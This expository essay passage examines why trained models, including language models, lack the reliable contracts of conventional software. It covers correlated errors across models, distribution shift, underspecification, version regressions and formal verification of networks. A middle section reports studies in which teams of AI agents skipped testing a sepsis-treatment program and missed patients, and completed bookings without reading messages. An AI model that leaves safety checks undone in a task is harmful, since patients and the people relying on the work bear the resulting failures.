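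In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent at the low failure rates life-critical software requires. They also argue that the other arguments for independence are too weak to make it an axiom.

AI has made it easier to write many versions of a program, so researchers have repeated the experiment. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. At least two programs failed on the same input 429 times in a million, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs contained the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points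 fit inside a circle of a certain size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting still helped. When Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures. The worst groups still failed 419 times, because voting cannot correct a mistake that most of the group makes.

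Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found the same pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Combining five versions raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement expected if the versions had failed independently. When all the versions came from the same model, they achieved less than 30% of the expected improvement.

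### Models that make the same mistakes

Language models also tend to give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even those from different companies. More accurate models are therefore not necessarily better backups for one another.

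This can make a vote worse than a single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model alone was right 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote did not show which one.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel of models contains. Nine models from seven families had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli used a standard formula for the number of independent votes that a panel is worth:

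k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the questions, while its best member was right on 71.8%. If the judges had been independent, the panel's predicted accuracy would have been about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time. Answers were scored against the majority view of 100 people, so some of the errors may have been reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. But Kohli found that people's disagreement about each question explained only a small part of the shortfall.

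Even if we know how often each pair of models fails together, we can't predict how often all of them will. For example, three models could each be wrong on half the questions, with any two of them failing independently. All three might then be wrong together on a quarter of the questions, or on none.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found evidence of such a gap in practice. All 67 models tested were wrong on the same 5.2% of a set of 330 mathematics problems, more than the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. No method that selects one of the models' answers could have been right on those problems. The finding is based on only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model look wrong.

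### Teams of agents

Companies now connect models in more complicated ways than voting. An AI agent is a model that can use tools and take a series of actions, and a team of agents can divide up a job and send one another messages. Each agent is a component of the team, so we can use the team to test directly whether good behaviour in the parts produces good behaviour in the whole.

The connections between parts can affect the whole even when the parts behave almost the same. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between services with limited capacity. Each agent also received a number, which was the same for all nine agents in some groups and different for each agent in others. Agents in both kinds of group saw the same collection of numbers overall, and in two of the models they chose each service at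 nearly the same rate. Yet the groups whose members received different numbers left less capacity unused. Statistics about the individual agents would not have revealed this difference.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams made from the same model, using five models from the AI company Anthropic. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose a compromise. A single agent wrote the whole program, while in a team a manager divided the work among eight coders.

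With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17, so a developer could not have predicted the results on one task from the results on the other.

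The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference shrank to 4 points when the analysis controlled for those three behaviours. The evidence for this explanation was weaker in the news task. In contract terms, each coder had a specification for one module, but together those specifications did not ensure that the whole program met its safety goal.

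Letting the agents discuss the work in a group chat or review one another's code did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to make one coder responsible for meeting it, with permission to change any file. This brought the sepsis results back to the range of the single agents. The comparison is limited because catching fewer cases also saved money and all the models came from one company. But it gives good reason not to infer a team's safety from tests of the model on its own.

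The agents in that study shared a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each served a different person and had to share a resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. It compared teams of these agents with a single agent that served everybody, in 77 scenarios with up to five models. The table gives results for two of the models when the agents in a team could send messages. The first two rows are percentages of the best achievable value. The clinic row is the percentage of cases in which an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who gave up the slot got a new one.

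| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for a software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In a fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. The single agent honoured one person's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

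The single agent does better partly because it receives everyone's information directly, but teams also failed when one of their agents had all the information it needed. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed to book an urgent patient whose details had arrived over several calls, some agent knew all the relevant facts. Agents in larger teams also left more to others. In the budget scenarios, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

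Paliskara and colleagues found remedies, but each suited a particular setting. Adding a team leader improved the use of the computing budget. In the group bookings, allowing only a leader to check out made almost no difference, because the failures came from agents completing orders before reading their messages. When the booking software blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when the researchers simply reran them. At the clinic, stricter instructions about booking raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above that of the single agent. The researchers could identify these remedies only by running whole teams and studying how they failed.

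## What a trained model promises

Adding up the error rates of separate modules works only if each rate holds for the inputs its module receives. It may not, because a trained model's guarantee holds only for data like its test data (premise 3).

### An average over one distribution

Unlike a sorting routine's promise, the figure of under 1% errors that Bottou imagined for an object recogniser is an average. To state it exactly, let D be a distribution that gives the probability of each picture x together with its right answer y. Let the loss ℓ be 1 if the model's answer f(x) is wrong and 0 if it is right. The claim is then about the expected loss under D:

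R_D(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)] < 0.01, for pairs (x, y) from D

Developers estimate this average from a test set. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe such a test as a contract about the model's aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution.

Now suppose D becomes a different distribution, D′. If pictures of kind k make up a share p_k of the total, and the model gets a fraction e_k of them wrong, the expected loss is the sum of p_k × e_k over all the kinds. Say 99% of the test pictures show daylight scenes, with 0.5% errors, and 1% show night scenes, with 40% errors:

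0.99 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 40% ≈ 0.9%

The maker can honestly advertise under 1% errors. But a customer with security cameras might have night scenes in half of the pictures:

0.5 × 0.5% + 0.5 × 40% ≈ 20%

The model is the same and makes the same mistakes on the same pictures. *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on building software around trained models, gives the starker example of a hypothetical driverless train whose obstacle detector is right 99.99% of the time on average but consistently fails to detect wheelchair users.

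The same arithmetic shows that premise 3 is a little too strict. If no pair (x, y) becomes more than c times as common under D′ as it was under D, then the error rate cannot grow by more than a factor of c:

R_D′(f) ≤ c × R_D(f)

A promise of under 1% therefore becomes a promise of under 2% if no kind of picture becomes more than twice as common. For the security cameras, c is 50 and the limit is about 45%, which is too high to be of much use. For pictures that could never have come from D, such as those from a new kind of camera, no value of c works and the test gives no limit. To use the formula, a customer also has to know how the two distributions differ. Bottou suggested conformal prediction as a route to stronger contracts. It attaches a stated error rate to sets of possible answers, but its basic form also assumes that the new data resemble the data used to set it up.

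A model may still work well on unfamiliar data. Premise 3 is about what a good test score entitles a user to expect, and Norvig (2017), in the lecture *Creating Software with Machine Learning*, explained why the score can mislead. Researchers had changed a picture of a panda so slightly that no person could see the difference, and the model then classified it as a gibbon. (A proof of local robustness would rule out such an error for small changes to a given picture.) Norvig now thought that models were right only in narrow corridors among all possible pictures, and scored well because "everybody takes almost exactly the same picture". He had previously assumed that they went wrong mainly near the borders between categories.

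### A model that produces its own data

So far the model has stayed fixed while the world changed. Bottou also considered systems that keep retraining and whose own output can change D.

His example was a website that shows a list of items, such as search results or advertisements, and wants the most appealing ones at the top. A common model of clicks multiplies two numbers:

P(click) = F(position) × G(context, item)

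F is the effect of the position on the page, and G is the item's appeal in that context, such as a certain kind of search. The form is convenient because the site can sort the items by G.

Suppose the model is slightly wrong, because the true effect of position also depends on the context. Bottou gave these true values for two contexts, each with two items to show:

| Context | Effect of top position | Effect of second position | Appeal of better item | Appeal of worse item |
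|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| C2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The model has only one F for both contexts, and Bottou specified only that it lies somewhere in between. Take 0.7 for the top position and 0.3 for the second. Assume also that each retraining uses only the clicks since the last one, and that there are enough visitors to measure click rates accurately. The algorithm then estimates an item's appeal by dividing its click rate by 0.7 or 0.3:

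| Context | Item on top | Estimated appeal of top item | Estimated appeal of second item | Order after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Better | 0.8 × 0.12 / 0.7 = 0.137 | 0.2 × 0.10 / 0.3 = 0.067 | Same |
| C1 | Worse | 0.8 × 0.10 / 0.7 = 0.114 | 0.2 × 0.12 / 0.3 = 0.080 | Same |
| C2 | Better | 0.6 × 0.12 / 0.7 = 0.103 | 0.4 × 0.10 / 0.3 = 0.133 | Swapped |
| C2 | Worse | 0.6 × 0.10 / 0.7 = 0.086 | 0.4 × 0.12 / 0.3 = 0.160 | Swapped |

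In C1, the top position attracts more clicks than the model allows for, and the algorithm attributes the extra clicks to the item. Whichever item starts on top stays there, even if it is the worse one, unless the other is more than 1.7 times as appealing. In C2, the top position attracts fewer clicks than the model allows for, so the top item looks worse than it is, and the two items swap places at every retraining. An item would have to be nearly 1.6 times as appealing as the other to stay on top in C2, but the better item is only 1.2 times as appealing.

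If the worse item is stuck on top in C1, the site gets 10.4 clicks per 100 page views instead of 11.6. An ordinary test on fresh data from the same page would not reveal the mistake. The model correctly predicts that the worse item will get 0.7 × 0.114 = 0.08 clicks per view in the top position, so it would get a perfect score. It is wrong only about the order that the site never shows. In C2, the model also gets a perfect score until the site acts on its predictions. The worse item then moves to the top, where the model predicts 9.3 clicks per 100 views but the item gets 6.

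Engineers can fix this system by showing the items in random order to a few visitors and measuring the effect of position in each context. But first someone has to suspect that the model is wrong, and Bottou's other example shows how random trials can also mislead.

### Two teams on one web page

A red team writes the code that chooses which content a page recommends, and a blue team writes the code that sets fonts and colours for everything on the page. The red team can estimate click rates only for recommendations that visitors have seen often enough, so its code includes a small proportion of random ones. These reduce clicks somewhat, but the system needs them to discover better recommendations.

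The blue team's job is to emphasise what visitors will like, so it trains its own click model. Using the model, the team easily finds that some of the red team's recommendations are not very good, and the page begins to show them in smaller type.

When the red team analyses its random recommendations, it sees little room for improvement and makes fewer of them. It also tries adding features to its click model, but each time performance falls in a randomised test, probably because the new features bring up items that the blue team's code then prints in small type. The red team is delighted and concludes that it got its model right the first time.

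Both teams followed good practice. The red team's experiments were valid only if the rest of the page treated random recommendations like any others, and neither team had any reason to write that assumption down. Bottou argued that relying on a manager or software architect to catch such problems through close supervision does not scale beyond two teams.

### Changing anything changes everything

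Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google published similar complaints in the same year, in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. Software developers use "technical debt" to mean the extra work that quick work creates later. The paper argued that systems with trained models build up this debt in ways that ordinary code does not. It described a web page much like Bottou's, on which one system selects products and another selects related reviews, and each changes what visitors click on in the other's part. Such loops can also connect separate companies, as when two investment firms' stock-prediction models affect each other through the market.

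"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" describes the principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model combines many input signals, and if the distribution of one changes, retraining may alter the importance of all the others. Adding or removing a signal, or adjusting a training setting, may have the same effect.

An improvement can therefore do harm. Suppose a model that predicts delivery times takes its distances from another model, whose distances are always 10% too long. The delivery model will have learned to allow for this. If the distance team corrects the error, the predicted delivery times will be too short. The distance team may not know that anyone uses its figures, because other teams often start using a model's output without telling its owners. Sculley and colleagues recommended using a frozen version of such an input until someone has checked the new one,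 though the frozen version gradually goes out of date.

A programmer can replace a sorting routine with a faster version without checking which programs use it, because any version that meets the specification is acceptable. In practice, other programs sometimes rely on quirks of the old version, but then the specification shows whose code needs fixing.

Norvig's complaint about debugging was about the same loss of boundaries. In a traditional program, if a module receives good data and outputs bad data, the bug must be in that module. He saw no way to isolate a bug like this in a machine-learning system, because "everything affects everything now".

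### Equal scores, different models

An engineer can replace one standard screw with another because the specification covers everything that matters. D'Amour and colleagues tested whether two models with the same test score are interchangeable in this way. They trained 50 copies of an image-recognition network on the same pictures with the same program. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training.

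The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pictures, at about 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, their average accuracy was only 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary pictures barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well on the test but behave differently elsewhere. The developer then does not know which flaws a given model has. A different problem arises when the training data give every model the same flaw. For example, one network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. A developer who knows about such a flaw can check every model for it.

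The problem also appeared in a medical system that detects diabetic eye disease. Ten copies that differed only in the random starting point of their final stage of training varied more in accuracy on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data than on pictures from familiar cameras. Two of the copies gave probabilities that were similarly reliable for the four familiar cameras but clearly differed in reliability for the new one. Only 287 test pictures came from the new camera, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but chance would not easily explain the difference.

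These 2020 findings add to premise 3. A test score does not limit a model's errors on unfamiliar data, and it also does not show which of many possible behaviours the buyer has acquired. The researchers advised testing explicitly for each behaviour that matters, such as accuracy with a new camera.

### When the users change

Language models have since replaced image recognisers as the most widely used trained models, and their inputs shift whenever people ask for different things. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied this shift in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, using real requests sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They trained three small open models on requests and answers from one period, group of users or place, then tested each on requests from another. They compared its answers with those of a model trained on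 data from the same source as the test requests, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better.

| What changed | Lost to the rival | Beat the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 44% | 37% |
| Group of users | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 88% | 1% |

The average loss of 73% that Seegmiller and Preum report is the share of comparisons lost, not a 73% drop in accuracy. A model can lose nearly every comparison by a small margin and still give acceptable answers.

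The passage of time did fairly little damage, though the losses tended to grow with the gap between training and use. By the researchers' main measure of similarity, on which 1 means identical, requests from different groups of users were slightly more alike (0.61) than requests from different periods (0.54), yet the models lost twice as often in the comparison between groups. The design may explain part of this. The rival's training data also covered the earlier months in the comparison over time, but came only from the test group in the comparison between groups, and heavy users often sent the same template repeatedly. Still, the result casts doubt on using a measure of how far the data have shifted to predict how much worse the model will be.

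### New versions of the same model

A model's behaviour on the same inputs can also change when the developer replaces it with a newer version. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They counted "negative flips", questions that the old version answered correctly and the new one answers wrongly.

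In the five main comparisons, the new version scored between 4 and 20 percentage points higher on average. But on one set of programming problems, where the old versions had solved between 43 and 125, every new version failed on 10 to 17 problems that its predecessor had solved, or at least 8% of them. One problem asks how many collisions occur when n cars drive towards n others. The old model's program correctly returned n², but the new model's returned n(n − 1)/2.

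The new version more than meets the old promise, which covered only average performance. But a programmer whose software relied on one of the answers that the new version gets wrong is still worse off.

Sheng and Lu looked for a warning sign that would let users send risky questions back to the old model. On one set of multiple-choice questions, ranking questions by the new model's confidence rated a flip as riskier than a non-flip 59% to 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure rose to between 82% and 85% among questions the old model had answered correctly, but users do not normally know which questions those are. Other signals worked better for programming and harder mathematics, but none worked best on every task. Only one of three trials that sent the riskiest 10% of questions to the old model clearly improved overall accuracy. Sheng and Lu left out the largest commercial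 models and switched off step-by-step reasoning in the one model that had it, so flips may be rarer in the best current systems.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual check of several versions of Anthropic's Claude. Their code for databases and logins was mostly stable across versions, but their output on tasks that required a fixed format was not. One version wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python, and another wrapped its answers in extra data. Changes like these can stop a larger program from working even when the content of the answer is right. On one database task, Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a safety test the next. *Test Before You Deploy* suggests that Anthropic had changed its infrastructure without announcing it, but a single failure could also be chance, because language models usually choose their words partly at random.

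### Whether more data makes shift rare

One reply is that all this may matter less as training data grow, because hardly any picture will be unlike the training data once they include pictures of nearly everything. Part of this is clearly true. Researchers used to test image models by adding blur, noise or simulated snow to ordinary pictures, and the models did badly. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that collections of pictures from the web already contain blurred and noisy ones, so these tests no longer present modern models with anything new, and the models now do well on them.

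To find out whether such models can also cope with something new, Li and colleagues invented six distortions that hardly ever occur on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures, and another covers it with unrelated stickers. A large model trained on web pictures had to sort the results into 16 categories, such as dog, boat and chair:

| Pictures | Accuracy before training on the distortions | Accuracy after |
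|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| Uneven brightness | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Digital glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |

Nobody could have predicted the results in the second column from the 99.8% figure. The improvement after further training shows that the distorted pictures still contained enough information to identify most of the objects.

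But the scores are low partly because the pictures are hard. The researchers made the strongest distortions so severe that people or a standard model could only guess. When 19 people tried the same task in a laboratory, the best models generally matched or beat the best person, and on the stickers the best model was far ahead. A few years earlier, people had easily beaten the models on tests of this kind. Large training sets have therefore made models much better at handling unfamiliar pictures, in addition to making fewer pictures unfamiliar.

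The distortions are artificial, and they don't show how often a model in ordinary use will meet something equally strange. Bottou said in 2015 that "all large scale datasets are biased". The language models in Seegmiller and Preum's study had all been trained on enormous amounts of text before the experiment, but the results still depended on whose requests they were trained on last. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a larger image model that had first been trained on about 300 million pictures. It was more accurate on altered pictures than the smaller network, but its copies still differed from one another much more on some of those pictures than on ordinary ones.

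Broader training data would not prevent negative flips, which occur even when the questions stay the same, or the two teams' problems, which came from each other's code. Broader test data also make the average error rate less informative for any one user. If D covers every kind of picture on the web, a hospital's scans are a tiny share of it, and the model could get all of them wrong without visibly changing the advertised error rate. The hospital would have to test the model on its own scans.

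## Whether the task can be specified at all

A hospital can test a model on its own scans because a radiologist can give the right answer for each one, even though nobody can write down the rule the radiologist follows. In his 2015 slides, Bottou treated the lack of such rules as the reason people use machine learning. This lack is also a more fundamental cause of weak contracts than changes in the data, because nobody can prove a model correct without stating exactly what it should do, even if the model works well.

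### Connected shapes and mice

Bottou compared two questions about a drawn shape. One is whether the shape is connected, meaning that a path inside the shape joins any two of its points. A short program can answer this by marking one black pixel, then marking the black neighbours of marked pixels until it finds no more. The shape is connected if every black pixel is then marked.

This program is easy to prove correct. It marks only pixels connected to the starting pixel by a path. It cannot miss any of them, because the path to a missed pixel would include a marked pixel next to an unmarked one, and the program does not stop while such a pair remains. The proof covers every possible picture.

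The other question is whether the shape represents a mouse. A programmer could require round ears and a long tail, but a curled-up mouse might fail that test and a rat might pass it. Bottou calls such rules heuristic specifications. Collecting more examples makes them harder to write but helps learning algorithms.

People recognize the mouse easily, but they may have to trace a tangled shape with a finger to see whether it is connected. Simple learning machines also have trouble with connectedness. The slides cite Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1960s proof that a perceptron, an early kind of neural network, cannot decide whether a shape is connected if each of its units takes input from only a few pixels.

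### The argument from missing specifications

Put in steps, the argument is:

1. A proof that a program is correct requires a specification that settles which outputs are right for every input.
2. Tasks such as recognising a mouse have no such specification.
3. People use machine learning for tasks of this kind.
4. So nobody can prove a trained model correct, and the reason lies in the task as well as the method.

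A proof of correctness shows that a program meets its specification, so it requires a specification. But a guarantee can also rest on statistics, because people can label test pictures without having a rule for doing so. Bottou wrote that machine learning "replaces the missing specification by lots of data" and concluded that the field cannot do without experiments.

One could object to step 2 by defining a picture of a mouse as one that most people would call a mouse, but applying this definition requires asking people about each picture, so it can support a test but not a proof about all pictures. A test set also captures only part of the concept. A car in an unlikely setting is still a car, even if the data contains no such picture. Bottou therefore considered recognising a concept a stronger contract than classifying well under a particular distribution.

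If the first two steps are right, they apply to any recogniser, whether or not it learned from data. A programmer who wrote one by hand, using rules about ears and tails, could not prove it correct either. Nor could anyone prove that the inspectors who look for cracks in engine parts will always judge correctly.

Step 3 is false as a general claim. Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, noted that some networks proposed for aviation replace existing methods only to save memory or computing time. The older method can then supply the specification that a mouse recogniser lacks. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), he suggested that it may be possible to show that such networks have no unintended functions. Dmitrii Kirov, also at Collins, listed saving computing resources among the reasons for using machine learning on aircraft in his keynote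 *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation* (Kirov, 2026).

### Full specifications, reference programs and partial properties

A full specification settles which outputs are acceptable for every permitted input, as the definition of connectedness does. A reference program can serve as one if engineers trust it. If f is the network and g is the program it imitates, the requirement is

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ δ for every input x in a stated set,

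where δ is the largest acceptable difference.

The ACAS X family of collision-avoidance systems stores its decision logic as a large table of numbers. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2019) studies neural networks that replace such tables. MathWorks has presented a Collins method for networks that approximate a function with a few bounded inputs. The method divides the possible inputs into regions and tries to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold at every point in each region.

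A proof of this kind shows that the network closely matches the reference program, including its mistakes. If the table gives bad advice for some encounter, the network will too.

A partial property rules out some wrong outputs without identifying the right one. Three common kinds are:

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Output range | f(x) lies between two stated limits for every x in a stated set |
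| Monotonicity | If an input rises, f(x) never falls (or never rises, depending on the task) |
| Local robustness | The answer stays the same, or nearly the same, for every x within a stated distance of a given input |

In an annual contest, programs called verifiers try to prove or refute many kinds of properties that researchers have written for neural networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the networks, the properties and the results. Several of the tasks are much more clearly specified than recognising a mouse.

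One set of networks does jobs inside computer systems, such as predicting where a record lies in a database. The specifications limit the prediction error and, for some networks, also require a larger input to produce a larger output. The best verifier proved all 194 properties in this set.

Another network predicts how to run an electricity grid. Its specifications come from physics and equipment limits. For instance, power must balance at each junction, and no line may carry more than its limit. The best verifier proved that violations would stay within a set tolerance in 62 of 69 cases and found larger violations in six. These specifications are still incomplete, because a plan can meet them all and cost far more than necessary.

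### A network that estimates the life of a bearing

The networks Collins contributed to the contest estimate the remaining useful life of a mechanical part, such as a bearing. They take a series of sensor readings over time and output a single number. An airline could use the estimate to replace parts when they are worn rather than at fixed intervals. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a joint project with Collins that reported in April 2023, used an estimator of this kind for maintenance on the ground.

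There are three networks of different sizes, all trained on the same records of parts wearing out in flight. Collins wrote three kinds of property for them:

- **Robustness.** The verifier starts from a real example in the test data and lets between 2 and 16 of the input numbers vary by 5% to 40%. The estimate must stay close to its original value.
- **Monotonicity.** The readings shift in one direction by 5% to 20% from a real example. If they shift towards more wear, the estimated life must not rise.
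- **If-then ranges.** If the readings lie within certain ranges, the estimate must lie within an expected range.

The 2026 contest included 62 of these properties. Seven verifiers settled all of them, proving 45 and finding counterexamples to the other 17. Computing power is therefore no longer the obstacle for these networks and properties, and the value of the results depends mainly on what the properties cover.

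Collins supplied a script that generates robustness and monotonicity properties around randomly chosen test examples, and the contest gives a verifier the same credit for a proof as for a counterexample, so the figures do not mean that the estimator is 73% safe. A counterexample may not reveal a fault in the network. If 16 readings really change by 40%, the bearing may be wearing out quickly, and a good estimator should then change its answer. An engineer has to decide whether the network is too sensitive or the property is too strict.

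A proof of robustness ensures that a little sensor noise won't make the estimate drop from 400 hours to 40. But a network that gives 400 hours for every bearing is robust. It also satisfies monotonicity, because its estimate never rises as wear increases. Monotonicity prevents the dangerous error of predicting a longer life for a bearing that shows more wear, but it does not ensure that the estimate falls fast enough.

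The if-then properties can rule out the network that always outputs 400, because a badly worn bearing should have a much shorter estimate, but they allow errors inside the permitted range. If a bearing has 100 hours left and the range for its readings is 50 to 200 hours, a network that estimates 180 hours satisfies the property. If its estimate also changes little with noise and falls steadily with wear, the network meets all three kinds of requirement, yet the bearing fails 80 hours before the airline expects it to.

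In *Benchmark*, Kirov and Rollini (2024) call stability and monotonicity "non-functional requirements". These requirements describe how an estimate should respond to changes in the readings, and they would apply equally to accurate and inaccurate estimators.

The robustness and monotonicity proofs also hold only near the chosen examples, whereas engineers would like the estimate to be stable for all realistic readings. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) replaced this global requirement with local ones at the test data points. They left the question of how closely the local requirements approximate the global one for later work. The estimate could therefore be unstable for a reading far from every test point without contradicting any of the proofs.

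Some failures may not appear in the readings. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) presents an engine-life estimator designed so that its output stays within limits and changes in only one direction as estimated damage grows. The paper describes these properties as provable but not yet proved, since the researchers had not run a verifier. It also acknowledges that its rule for the end of an engine's life cannot cover a failure that the model does not register.

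Unlike a mouse, a bearing's remaining life can be defined exactly, as the time until the bearing fails. Engineers can measure it by running the bearing until failure. But two bearings with identical readings can fail at different times, so no estimator that uses only those readings can be exactly right about both.

Makers of engine discs don't know when each disc will crack, so they set one life limit for all discs of a type. Classical engineering can therefore give a useful guarantee without a specification that requires the right answer in every case. For a network that estimates the remaining life of bearings, an equivalent guarantee might limit how often it overestimates. That guarantee would need evidence about real bearings as well as proofs about the network.

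### Whether partial properties are enough for safety

A defender of machine learning can reply that safety rarely requires every answer to be right. An engine's certificate mainly limits dangerous failures, and a short list of properties might similarly rule out a trained model's dangerous errors while allowing harmless ones.

Checking a partial property works when the output alone reveals the danger. If a drug is harmful to any patient above 5 milligrams an hour, a proof that a pump's controller never exceeds that rate rules out those overdoses, even if nobody can specify the best dose for each patient. Such checks can also expose faults that ordinary tests might miss. Cofer reported that a verifier checked a Boeing collision-avoidance network and confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from another one flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. But the verifier also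 found that the aircraft fails to turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance, which nobody had intended.

The reply is much weaker when an output is dangerous only because it is false. "No pedestrian ahead" is safe on an empty road but dangerous on a crowded street. An estimate of 180 hours is safe for a bearing that will last 300 hours but not for one that will last 100. No limit on the output alone can separate these cases. The property would have to include whether a pedestrian is there or how long the bearing will last, and people use a model because nobody has a reliable rule for working those out from its inputs.

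Adding properties narrows the gap, but developers cannot easily tell when the list is complete. Cofer put "Are requirements complete?" first among the challenges of assuring machine learning. Cofer also observed that perception, one of machine learning's strengths, is the hardest part to verify, because the networks are large and their requirements are difficult to state. Conventional software can also have incomplete requirements, as the Mars Polar Lander showed, but its developers can question any code they cannot trace to a requirement.

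### Specifying the car instead of the camera

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a way around the missing specification. Formal verification needs three things: a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to check. For a network that distinguishes people from other objects, they considered the property hard to write down, and "perhaps even impossible" if the task resembles the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. (Specifying a general-purpose chatbot is harder still.)

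Their solution was to specify the whole system. For example, a self-driving car should keep a minimum distance from every object while it moves. An engineer can state this requirement without defining what a pedestrian looks like. The car's network could then make many harmless mistakes, such as taking a cyclist for a pedestrian, as long as the car keeps its distance from both.

Seshia and colleagues also recommended specifications that yield a number instead of a yes or no. If d(t) is the car's distance from the nearest object at time t, and d_min is the required distance, one such number is

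m = the smallest value of d(t) − d_min during the journey.

The car meets the requirement if m is zero or more, and a larger m means a wider margin. Developers can search for the conditions that make m smallest, and a learning algorithm can train a car to increase m.

Work on collision avoidance shows how this can succeed. Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, point out that researchers usually check the networks for ACAS Xu, the drone version of ACAS X, in isolation. They propose properties that cover the whole encounter between two aircraft. Julian had already proved such properties for systems inspired by ACAS X. His method bounds the advice the network can give, then works out every way an encounter could unfold. Some of the networks were safe in every case as long as the aircraft's movements stayed within assumed limits, but unsafe encounters became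 possible when he relaxed those limits.

However, these networks receive a few numbers about the positions and movements of two aircraft, while a car first has to find the objects around it. If the car relies on a camera, a proof that it keeps its distance must assume something about how well the network detects objects, and that assumption is the specification nobody could write. Radar helps with the simplest requirement because it can measure the distance to an obstacle without identifying it. But a car that must brake for a child and not for a plastic bag needs to tell them apart.

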